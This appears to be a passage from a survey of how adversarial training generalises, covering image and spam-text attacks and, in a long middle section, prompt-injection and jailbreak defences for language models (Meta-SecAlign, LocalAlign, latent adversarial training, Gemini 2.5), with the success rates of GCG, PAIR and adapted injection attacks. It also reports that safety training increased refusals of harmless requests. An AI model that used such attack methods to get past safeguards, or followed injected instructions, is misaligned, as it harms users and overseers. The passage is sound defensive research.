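If training on one attack isn't enough, a defender can train on several. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two ways to do this. The maximum strategy runs every attack on each training image and trains only on the result with the highest loss, which matches an attacker who can choose freely among the attacks. The average strategy trains on all the results and averages their losses.

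They also proved that robustness to one type of attack can rule out robustness to another. A simplified version of their argument uses data with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature always equals the label. The other 900 features are weak, each with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the sign of their average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

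An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2, which makes their average point to the wrong label, but it can hardly change the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but if it attacked the weak features instead, it could move their average by only about 0.002. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the L-infinity attack, and one that uses the weak features resists the L1 attack.

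No classifier can resist both attacks. The L-infinity attack on an example labelled +1 leaves the strong feature close to +1 but makes the weak features point to −1. The L1 attack on an example labelled −1 can produce the same strong feature and the same distribution of weak ones. Whichever label the classifier gives such an input, it is wrong for one of the two examples. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, which is no better than guessing.

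Real images needn't have this structure, so the proof shows only that a conflict is possible. Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR10. No model trained on several attacks was as robust to each of them as a model trained on that attack alone.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the attack used in training. The maximum strategy finishes a separate attack for each norm and then picks one, while their method, multi steepest descent, chooses at every step. It computes the best next step from the current perturbation under each norm, brings each candidate back within that norm's limit, and continues from the candidate with the highest loss. The search can switch norms along the way and reach perturbations that no separate attack would find, while always staying within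 at least one of the limits.

#### Separate copies for separate attacks

A more recent approach trains a separate copy of the network for each task and merges the copies. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, use up to three copies of the same design, which learn from clean images, L-infinity attacks and L2 attacks respectively. The method works as follows:

1. Each copy trains on its own task, with its own learning rate and other settings.
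2. After every update, a global network moves 0.1% of the way towards a weighted average of the copies' weights.
3. From epoch 75 of 120, every copy restarts from the global network's weights once every five epochs, then specialises again.
4. The global network is the final model, so it is no larger than an ordinary one.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for L-infinity and 128/255 for L2. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. The last column uses severe versions of common corruptions such as blur and noise, which were absent from training.

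| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 75.2 |
| L-infinity and L2, averaged | 85.6 | 39.5 | 61.3 | 74.0 |
| Multi steepest descent | 82.9 | 46.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 |
| Generalist, L-infinity and L2 | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 | 76.4 |
| Generalist, clean and L-infinity | 89.1 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 77.7 |
| Generalist, all three | 88.0 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 77.8 |

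The averaged strategy gained about four points against L2 attacks and lost five against L-infinity attacks, the conflict Tramèr and Boneh described. Merging separate copies avoided the loss. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 35.9% under L-infinity attacks and from 57.3% to 59.0% under L2 attacks.

Among the Generalist models, most of the advantage on corruptions seems to come from learning clean images well. Wang and colleagues instead take the corruption results as evidence that more copies help with unseen perturbations, but adding the L2 copy to the clean and L-infinity pair raised accuracy on corruptions by only 0.1 points, while replacing the L2 copy with a clean one raised it by 1.3. Corruptions are also a weak test of unseen attacks, because the blur or noise isn't chosen to do the most harm.

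The 45.8% score for multi steepest descent looks doubtful. On a related set of milder corruptions, the same method scored 48.0% with this network and 85.8% with a larger one, and network size is unlikely to explain the difference. The 45.8% may come from a fault in the test, so it is weak evidence that joint attacks damage robustness to corruptions.

### Bounding what a person would notice

A defender can try to describe what attacks have in common instead of adding them one by one. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, started from the idea that an attacker wants the image to look unchanged. A perturbation set containing every image that looks the same to a person would include faint noise, slight warping and small colour shifts, without the defender having to list them.

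Nobody has an exact formula for what looks the same, so they used a neural network to approximate it. Perceptual adversarial training works in these steps:

1. Pass the clean image x and the altered image x′ through a network and record its internal activations at several layers. The network can be a separate one or the classifier itself.
2. Normalise the activations and join them into one long list, φ(x) or φ(x′).
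3. Measure the distance d(x, x′) as the L2 size of φ(x) − φ(x′).
4. Search for an x′ that gives the classifier a high loss while keeping d below a fixed limit.
5. Update the classifier to give x′ the correct label.

Step 4 is harder than in ordinary adversarial training. An attack can stay within an L-infinity limit by clipping each pixel, but there is no equally simple way to keep d within its limit. The search therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever d exceeds the limit, and increases the penalty as it proceeds.

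In a study with human participants, the distance agreed fairly well with people's judgements of which changes were visible. The team then tested the method on CIFAR10 and ImageNet-100 against five other kinds of attack, including L-infinity and L2 changes, warping and recolouring. An image counted as correct only if the model resisted all five. By that measure, the perceptually trained model was more than twice as accurate as the next best model, although it had been trained on none of the five.

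The result is strong evidence that a broad perturbation set helps, but it depends on how well the distance matches human perception. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen had already shown in 2019 that an attacker can fool such learned distances, producing image pairs whose measured similarity contradicts what people see. A limit on perceptual distance also excludes attacks that are meant to be visible. For example, a stop sign with a graffiti-like sticker doesn't have to look like a clean sign, as long as passers-by ignore the sticker.

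### Rejecting uncertain inputs

Ordinary adversarial training requires the correct label everywhere inside the perturbation set and sets no target outside it. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) instead trained the model to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that it can reject the input. They hoped low confidence would extend beyond the training limit more easily than correct labels do.

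During training, half of each batch is clean. For the other half, the attack searches within an L-infinity limit of ε for the perturbation δ that gives the most confidence to any wrong label. The target output is then a mixture:

target = λ × (all probability on the correct label) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every label)

with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖ / ε)^10, where ‖δ‖ is the L-infinity size of the perturbation.

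For a clean image, λ is 1 and the target is the ordinary label. With ten classes and a perturbation of one tenth of the limit, λ is 0.35 and the correct label's target probability is 0.41. At half the limit, λ is 0.001 and every label's target probability is about 0.1.

After training, the defender chooses a confidence threshold that keeps 99% of the correctly classified clean images. The model rejects any input whose confidence is below the threshold, so an attack succeeds only if it produces a wrong label with confidence above it.

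The team trained only on L-infinity attacks and tested on larger L-infinity changes, L2, L1 and L0 attacks, and adversarial frames, which alter only the border of an image. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, their method improved robustness against all of these attacks and accuracy on clean images. The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time, using seven attacks for each threat model, including new ones that directly maximised confidence in a wrong label, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps.

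These error rates aren't directly comparable with those of a classifier that must classify every input. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working succeeds by causing a rejection. Rejection is useful where a person can check the input, but a car approaching a stop sign has to act even if its classifier rejects the image.

Tramèr (2022) later proved a general limit on such defences in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a model either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance ε of a clean image. Then someone with unlimited computing power could build a classifier that never rejects and is robust to distance ε/2. Given an altered input, this classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any point the original model accepts and returns that point's label. The clean image is one such point, and every other candidate lies within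 ε of the clean image, so the label must be correct. A very large gain from rejection would therefore imply that a classifier far more robust than any known one exists, which is a reason to look for a stronger attack before trusting the gain.

### What else affects robustness to unseen changes

Two models trained against the same attack can differ greatly in how well they resist other attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) measured this for image classifiers adapted from pretrained networks using a small dataset. The study tested combinations of 40 pretrained networks, two training losses and three adaptation methods on six datasets. All training used L-infinity attacks with a limit of 4/255.

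The tests covered 23 perturbations: four attack methods under each of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, and 11 common corruptions. The four L-infinity attacks used the same norm and limit as training, so 19 of the 23 were of unseen types.

One of the losses was ordinary adversarial training. The other, TRADES, adds two terms:

loss = (loss on the clean image) + β × (difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images)

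It trains the model to classify the clean image correctly and to give nearly the same answer after the attack. The study used β = 1.

Its overall score adds up accuracy on clean images, under attacks in the three norms and on corrupted images across all six datasets, so dividing by 30 gives an average accuracy. The best combination averaged 66%, using TRADES and a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt, pretrained on about 22,000 classes. The same network with ordinary adversarial training averaged 53%, and the worst of the 80 fully adapted combinations averaged 9%. The choice of network and loss therefore mattered a great deal, even though every combination was trained against the same attack.

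Convolutional networks gave the best result on all six datasets, despite the recent interest in vision transformers. The best average was 66% when networks were adapted for 50 passes over the data, 26% after five passes, and about 30% when training changed only the final layer. Networks that had already undergone adversarial training did best in the other two settings, but the best of them ranked ninth after 50 passes.

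The study also checked whether the same models did well on every type of perturbation. The average rank correlation between types was about 0.80 across all combinations, 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. A large model that leads on one type is therefore likely to do well on another, which is useful for choosing between models. But a high correlation doesn't mean that robustness fully transfers, since every model could lose 30 points on a new attack and keep its rank.

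The scores probably overstate security somewhat. The evaluators rotated the attack methods between images, so each image seems to have faced one method per norm rather than the strongest of four. Two fifths of the total score also comes from clean images and the L-infinity attacks used in training, rather than from unseen types.

### Spam messages with altered text

Attacks on text change characters or words instead of pixel values, and the kinds of change are easier to name. Salman, Islam and colleagues used this in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (September 2026) to test how far adversarial training generalises. They trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, to detect spam text messages, then altered spam messages in nine ways.

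Six of the changes were visible: adding a space inside a word, inserting, deleting, swapping or substituting characters, and replacing a word with a similar one. The other three exploited how computers encode text, by adding invisible characters, replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets (such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a"), or using control characters that reverse the displayed order of the text.

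The team trained one model on all nine changes and another on only two of them (inserted characters and invisible characters). The table shows the percentage of altered spam each model caught for the seven changes the second model was not trained on. The last column is the gap between the two trained models.

| Change | No adversarial training | Trained on two changes | Trained on all nine | Gap |
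|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added space | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 |
| Deleted character | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 |
| Substituted character | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | −0.3 |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | −0.3 |
| Swapped characters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| Reordered text | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues put the first five changes in the same family as inserted characters and the last two, reordering and look-alikes, in a different one. The gap was at most 2.3 points for the first five, 4.0 for reordering and 19.8 for look-alikes. They concluded that adversarial training protects against perturbations from the same family as those used in training, but not against attacks that work by a different mechanism.

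The first column makes that conclusion less certain, because a small gap within the family partly reflects how weak those attacks were. Even without adversarial training, BERT caught at least 94% of the messages in the first five rows, so the gap to full training could be at most 4.6 points. For look-alikes, the gap without adversarial training was 58.2 points.

A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement that the limited training achieved. This was about two thirds for look-alikes and reordered text, but only half for added spaces. By that standard, the protection generalised rather well from one family of changes to another. The percentages for the visible changes are rough, though, because the evaluation set had 300 spam messages and a difference of 0.3 points is about one message.

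The strength of the changes may also explain part of the pattern. The visible attacks could alter at most one character in each word on a list of common spam words, but the look-alikes didn't have this limit. The team also tested the retrained models on altered messages it had generated earlier, so the results don't include a new search for weaknesses, which real spammers could run.

Look-alike characters are still the most important failure, because they survived delivery to both Android and iPhone devices and readers can't tell them from the characters they replace. The reordering characters did not survive delivery, so that attack has little practical relevance for text messages.

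Combining different kinds of model helped about as much as the limited adversarial training. Ordinary BERT and two other classifiers, none of them adversarially trained, together caught 83.4% of messages with look-alikes when one vote was enough to flag a message. One of the other two, an LSTM, caught 72.4% alone, probably because it splits text into units differently. But this voting rule also lets through every model's false alarms.

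### Do image attacks come in families?

If training on one image attack protected against others in the same family, a defender could train on just one attack from each family. Some results fit this pattern. Training on rectangles protected against glasses and stickers, which also cover a small part of the object, and L-infinity training with a small limit gave good protection against L2 changes.

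Other results don't fit the idea that transfer depends on how similar the attacks are. L-infinity and L2 attacks both make norm-bounded changes to pixel values, yet the L2 score in Kang and colleagues' tests fell from 73.6 to 41.9 as L-infinity training became stronger. L2 training also helped against snow and warping, although neither seems closely related to L2 attacks. The clearest counterexample is the traffic-sign network from the location experiments, which failed when the same kind of patch was moved out of the corner used in training.

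A defender could define attack families more narrowly, by location and size as well as mechanism, but would then have many more to cover. A more serious problem is that researchers tend to define the families after seeing which attacks succeed. Perceptual training avoids this by fixing its perturbation set in advance, so a new attack is either inside the set or outside it. A convincing test of families defined by mechanism would name them before training and use held-out attacks strong enough to defeat an undefended model.

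## New kinds of prompt injection and jailbreak against trained language models

Language models are well suited to testing how well adversarial training generalises, because undefended ones follow most injections. A new injection can differ from the training injections in its wording, its goal or the task it interrupts. Models trained on simple injections resist many unfamiliar ones. They do worse when the injected request resembles the user's own, and much worse when the attacker searches for text that works against the trained model.

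### From everyday instructions to tool use

Meta-SecAlign's training set contains no tool calls or web pages. Chen and colleagues built its 19,157 examples from general instructions with data attached, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. They tested the model on other instructions and documents, on tool calling and on web navigation, using attacks absent from training. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for three versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

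| Test | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (instructions) | 95.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SEP (instructions) | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| TaskTracker (documents) | 19.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| InjecAgent (tool calling) | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AgentDojo (tool calling) | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| WASP (web), agent diverted at any point | 20.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| WASP (web), attack completed | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
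| AlpacaFarm, optimised injections | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

Resistance carried over well to tool calling and browsing. On WASP, Meta-SecAlign reduced the number of attacks that diverted the agent at any point from 17 to 1. This measure is more informative than the number of attacks completed, which was only 2 of 84 even for the undefended model. SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence, because that model rarely completed a task there.

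The transfer probably worked because the label on the data stayed the same. Tool outputs and web pages went into the same part of the input that held the dish names during training, so a model that had learned not to follow instructions there needed no training on tools. The protection depends on that label, so it doesn't cover agents that have to work out which text to trust without it.

Some commercial models have the opposite strengths. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 let through 0.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo but 52.6% of those in SEP, and Gemini 3 Pro let through 2.3% and 74.6% respectively. Their developers may have concentrated on attacks against agents, but both systems include undisclosed defences, so the cause is unclear.

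The last row of the table uses the same AlpacaFarm examples and attack goal as the first. The only major change is that the attacker uses GCG, which follows the model's gradients to find extra text that makes an injection work. Attack success against Meta-SecAlign rises from 0.5% to 47.1%, and this difference is almost entirely a search gap. The 47.1% is a lower bound because the search ran only once per example. GCG needs full access to the model's weights, which an attacker has for a published model like this one but usually not for a commercial one.

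Meta-SecAlign trains only on text, and Chen and colleagues report that an adaptive attack placed in images succeeds against their Qwen3.6-27B version.

### Wrong answers close to the right one

Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LocalAlign*, argue that the wrong answers targeted by training injections differ so much from the right ones that the model can easily learn to prefer the right ones. In their example, the user wants a true-or-false judgement about a weather forecast, and the right answer is "True". A typical Meta-SecAlign injection contains a multiplication problem with the answer "98". A real attacker might want a shopping assistant to recommend Product 3 instead of Product 1, and that wrong answer is much more similar to the right one.

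The argument is based on image classifiers, where a decision boundary separates inputs that get different labels. Adversarial training uses examples close to the boundary because easy ones hardly move it. Gong and colleagues imagine a similar boundary around a language model's correct response. Training against wrong answers close to the correct one tightens this boundary, while training against distant answers such as "98" leaves many wrong answers inside it.

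The direct evidence for this is weak. In 6,133 examples, wrong answers closer to the right one were more likely under a SecAlign-trained model, but the correlation between distance and log-probability was only −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in log-probability.

A more obvious way to get harder training examples is to run GCG on every one. Gong and colleagues estimate that this would take 31,928 GPU-hours, compared with about 5 for ordinary fine-tuning. LocalAlign makes the wrong answers harder instead:

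1. Train the model with Meta-SecAlign first, so that it usually prefers the user's instruction.
2. Prompt the model to write a new instruction of the same broad type as the user's. The model must be able to carry it out on the same data, and it must call for a different answer.
3. Record the answer to the new instruction as the wrong response.
4. Insert the new instruction into the data, and train the model to prefer the right response.

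For the weather forecast, the new instruction asks whether the forecast suggests rain, and the wrong response is "False".

Step 4 uses SecAlign's loss, but with a separate β for each example. The method first computes the margin

m = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

where y_w is the right response and y_l the wrong one. A small margin means that the model finds the wrong response nearly as likely as the right one. The method then sets

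β = 0.1 × exp( tanh( (μ − m) / σ ) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the batch. An example one standard deviation below the mean gets a β of about 0.21, and one equally far above it gets about 0.05, so the hard examples have more influence. The margin is a rough measure of closeness, since longer responses also tend to have lower probabilities.

#### Results on unfamiliar tasks

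The next table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six datasets not used in the defence training. In the columns marked "adapted", the attacker also imitates the markers that separate instructions from data.

| Dataset | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign | Meta-SecAlign, adapted | LocalAlign, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 44.0 | 8.0 | 55.0 | 23.0 |
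| Qasper | 83.0 | 45.0 | 7.0 | 56.0 | 9.0 |
| InjecAgent | 81.1 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| SEP | 91.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| MMLU | 90.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 0.2 |
| Open-Prompt | 87.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |

Meta-SecAlign looks much weaker here than in its own evaluation, especially on HotpotQA, where questions draw on several passages, and Qasper, where they are about a long scientific paper. LocalAlign does better on both. Its weakest results are on HotpotQA, perhaps because the model has to combine several passages and one of them contains the injection. On InjecAgent with Qwen3-4B, the adapted attacks succeeded 68.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 15.7% against LocalAlign.

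The near-miss answers account for only part of the improvement. When Gong and colleagues replaced them with ordinary SecAlign examples but kept the other steps, attack success on HotpotQA was 24%, still well below Meta-SecAlign's 44%. On InjecAgent, the same change raised attack success from 0% to 21.5%, so the near-miss answers were decisive there. Dropping any one of the method's six rules for writing the new instructions also raised attack success on HotpotQA, from 8% to between 13% and 27%.

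The evidence on optimised attacks is less convincing. Using an adapted version of GCG on AlpacaFarm, Gong and colleagues report success rates of 2.4% against Meta-SecAlign and 0.48% against LocalAlign, or five successes versus one on 208 examples. Their ordinary GCG attack succeeded only 26.9% of the time against the undefended model, while fixed templates reached 89.4%, so the search wasn't working well. It also never succeeded against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign, although the Meta-SecAlign paper reports 20.7% with GCG on the same benchmark.

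LocalAlign scored at most two points lower than Meta-SecAlign on tests of usefulness. The gap with the undefended models was larger on some tests. Llama's score for following precise instructions fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, and Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Most of each drop also occurred with Meta-SecAlign.

An attacker can also plant false information without giving the model any instruction. These attacks had an average success rate of 60.0% against the undefended model, 57.6% against Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% against LocalAlign. Training a model to ignore instructions in data offers little protection when the data is false, and Gong and colleagues don't claim that it should.

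### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, so the defender doesn't have to search for attack text. Earlier researchers had used it mainly as a low-compute defence against norm-bounded changes to images. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also helps against attacks that the developer didn't foresee.

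The method splits the network into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. The objective is

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the perturbation and ε is the limit on its size. Ordinary adversarial training adds δ to x instead.

Later layers tend to represent what an input means more than its exact form, so many different attacks may produce similar activations. If so, training against one perturbation of the activations could protect against a group of attacks that nobody has written yet. Some perturbations produce activations that no real input could, and training on those may be wasted. The defender also still has to choose a location for the attack, in this case a layer.

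Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier for one pass over the data and tested it on 18 kinds of attack it had not been trained on. They plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack for many training settings. The area under the curve of best trade-offs grew 68% more with latent adversarial training than with ordinary adversarial training. Most of the ordinary runs made the classifier less robust to the 18 attacks.

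The benefit for text was much smaller. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training improved the corresponding measure by only 1.1% more than perturbing the word embeddings did. For text generation, the team measured how well Llama-2-7B unlearned undesirable text but ran no jailbreaks. Results also depended on which layer was perturbed. The team chose the layer partly by how robust the model became, so the method may do worse when a defender has to choose without such a test.

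#### Aiming at a harmful response

In this objective, the perturbation only has to make the correct output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific target, a harmful response ỹ:

min over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ )

The model then trains to refuse the request while the perturbation pushes it towards ỹ. The team perturbed four layers spread through the network and also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

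The table gives jailbreak success rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column combines latent training with perturbations of the word embeddings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the deeper layers.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Response with a forced opening | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
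| Optimised text (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus optimised text | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The training included no written jailbreaks, so the improved resistance to them transferred from another kind of attack. Refusal training alone made PAIR slightly more successful, but adding the perturbations reduced its success. On Llama-2, the method matched or beat training on GCG attacks on all but one measure and used over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

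#### Covering more kinds of failure

A model trained this way can refuse a complicated optimised prompt but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training prompts that cover too little of ordinary language. Perturbing a narrow set of prompts is unlikely to make up for that. They therefore used a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a response to prompts that might produce it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective, and perturbed their embeddings during training.

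In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that pushing the model towards one fixed harmful response teaches it to resist only that style of failure. Earlier follow-ups such as ReFAT (2025) don't use a fixed response, but they suppress a single activation direction associated with refusal, which mostly produces direct compliance.

Their method learns many perturbations at once, without using a harmful response as a target. It adds each perturbation at an early layer and measures the average change this causes at a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. It chooses the perturbations to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are these changes. The nuclear norm is larger when the columns are longer and when they point in different directions, so the method favours perturbations whose effects are strong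 and differ from each other. For example, two columns of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

The table compares the approaches on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first four rows are average scores for harmful compliance, from 0 to 100, and the last row is the percentage of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Test | Original | Fixed harmful response | Generated prompts | Varied perturbations |
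|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text (GCG) | 49.9 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Search by another model (TAP) | 34.3 | 17.7 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Requests in other languages | 15.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Requests disguised as code | 23.3 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.6 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 12.5 |

Training towards a fixed response transferred well to optimised text and fairly well to other languages, but barely to code. The new method did better on code, which makes sense because some of its learned perturbations made the model respond in code during training. Training had therefore already included some code-style failures, although nobody had specified them in advance.

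In a separate test, the 64 most dissimilar perturbations protected the model as well as all 512, and a single perturbation aimed at a fixed response did much worse. Luoyu Chen and colleagues conclude that the variety of perturbations matters more than their number. They would also need to train with 64 similar perturbations to confirm that.

All the methods made the model refuse more harmless requests. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 10.0% to 19.5% with varied perturbations and to 38.4% with a fixed harmful response. Part of this training's apparent generalisation may be a greater tendency to refuse.

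### Searches aimed at the trained Gemini model

Google did train on attacks found by search. Shi and colleagues made the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations with different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. They ran three automated searches for successful injections, then had a model write thousands of variations on the results.
3. They generated safe responses with the help of a warning in the prompt, and discarded any response that still followed the injection.

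The model learned from these examples through supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning on adversarial examples in addition.

The team tested the result by running the same three kinds of search against Gemini 2.5. The average attack success rate across the searches and the email and calendar tools was 89.4% for Gemini 2.0 and 42.1% for Gemini 2.5. About 60% of the improvement came from the search that appends random tokens, whose average success rate fell from 86.7% to 2.1%. The average for the two searches that write injections in ordinary language fell less, from about 91% to 62%.

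The new results therefore came from familiar searches. Still, one of these searches produced the calendar injection mentioned earlier, which succeeded 94.6% of the time. Finding it took 2,160 queries, half as many as it took to find the best injection against Gemini 2.0 in the same setting, so training hadn't increased the number of queries needed there.

The two models also differ in much more than adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it more vulnerable to injections in ordinary language. If so, the training helped more than the comparison suggests. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial examples would isolate the training's effect, but the evaluation doesn't include one.

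In the calendar test, a simple warning after the untrusted data worked better than the adversarial training. It reduced the strongest search's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% with Gemini 2.5. Because the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, it could also block sharing that the user wants.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks bypass many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The low success rates for fixed attacks are therefore minimum estimates of what a determined attacker could achieve. They help to judge whether training carries over to new tasks and wording, but they can't show that a model is secure. For example, LocalAlign's 0% attack success rate on InjecAgent was measured with prepared templates, so it is comparable with Gemini's 18% on replayed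 attacks, not with the 94.6% from a new search.

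## Theory of learning against an unknown set of attacks

Experiments can test only the attacks that someone has thought of. Researchers use learning theory to study what a defender can guarantee against the rest. An example with only three features shows why such guarantees are hard to obtain.

On clean data, each of the features x1, x2 and x3 equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The attacker may set any one feature to any value between −3 and 3. For example, an attack on feature 1 can turn the clean input (1, 1, 1) into (−3, 1, 1).

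Suppose the defender simulates attacks on feature 1 alone. A classifier that returns the sign of feature 2 makes no training errors, but an attacker who changes feature 2 can defeat it on every example. A majority vote of the three features' signs also makes no training errors, and it resists an attack on any one feature because the attack changes at most one vote. The defender therefore cannot tell from the training error that the majority vote is more robust.

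Simulating attacks on all three features doesn't solve the problem if the classifier is linear, meaning that it returns the sign of w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3. Take an example with y = +1 and weights that aren't negative. The worst attack on feature 1 sets it to −3, and the classifier stays correct only if w2 + w3 > 3w1. Attacks on the other two features give two more conditions:

- w1 + w3 > 3w2
- w1 + w2 > 3w3

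Adding all three conditions gives 2S > 3S, where S is the total weight. No set of weights satisfies this. A negative weight makes this worse, because that feature then counts against the correct label even on clean data. Adding a constant to the score can protect one label, but it leaves the other open to attack.

Equal weights would be enough if the attacker's limit were 1 instead of 3, because 1 + 1 − 1 is still positive. The majority vote works for any limit because it caps how much a single feature can contribute.

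A defender therefore needs training attacks that cover every location and a type of model that can resist them all.

### Sparse attacks and truncation

A sparse, or L0, attack changes a few features by any amount. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies how well any classifier can do against such attacks on simple simulated data. Both labels are equally likely, and each of the d features equals the label times a fixed number, plus Gaussian noise. The attacker can set any k features to any values.

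Without an attacker, the best classifier for this data is linear. If the attacker can change even one feature, every linear classifier has a robust error of 50%, because one extreme value can outweigh all the others. Delgosha and colleagues replaced the ordinary weighted sum with a truncated one:

1. Multiply each feature by its weight.
2. Sort the products by size.
3. Discard the k largest and the k smallest.
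4. Add up the rest and return the sign of the total.

With three equally weighted features and k = 1, only the middle value remains, and its sign is the majority vote from the example.

Truncation helps because it discards products that an attacker pushes to extreme values, while moderate values do limited harm. Delgosha and colleagues proved that if the attacker changes k products, the truncated sum differs from the full sum on the clean input by at most 8k times the largest clean product. If 10,000 features each contribute 1 and the attacker changes 10 of them, the clean sum is 10,000 and the difference is at most 80. Truncation also works in the three-feature example, but the bound is too loose to show this, because it allows a difference of 8 from a sum of 3.

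A feature with an unusually large product weakens this guarantee. Their full method therefore first discards features that would do more harm than good under attack, a step they call filtration.

They also constructed an attack that no classifier can withstand. The attacker looks for features that support the correct label and randomly replaces some of them with noise. The replacement probabilities make the altered features equally likely under both labels, so they no longer carry any information about the label.

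Suppose the data have a million independent, equally informative features, and the best classifier is wrong about 16% of the time without an attack. By their formula, this attacker needs to change only about 800 features on average. For such data with d features, the threshold is close to √d, apart from logarithmic factors. Truncation almost cancels the attack when the attacker can change far fewer features than this, but no classifier does much better than guessing when the attacker can change far more.

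This threshold doesn't carry over directly to photographs. An 8 × 8 colour patch changes 192 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image, far more than √3,072 (about 55), but Rao and colleagues' best network still classified more than half of the test images correctly. Photographs contain a lot of redundant information, so their classes are much easier to tell apart than those in the simulated data.

#### Adding adversarial training

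Choosing which features to discard takes a lot of computation. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) showed that the defender can skip this step by choosing the weights that minimise the robust error of the truncated classifier, since a harmful feature can get a weight of zero. The paper also proved that on the same kind of simulated data, the best truncated classifier tolerates nearly as many changed features as the best classifier of any type, to a first approximation for large d.

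On real data, they found the weights by adversarial training. They truncated the input to two networks, trained them against attacks on 10 pixels, and compared them with versions without truncation that were trained the same way. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the attacker allowed 5,000 queries per image. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Network and data | Clean | 3 pixels changed | 8 pixels changed |
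|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected with truncation, MNIST | 98.7 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
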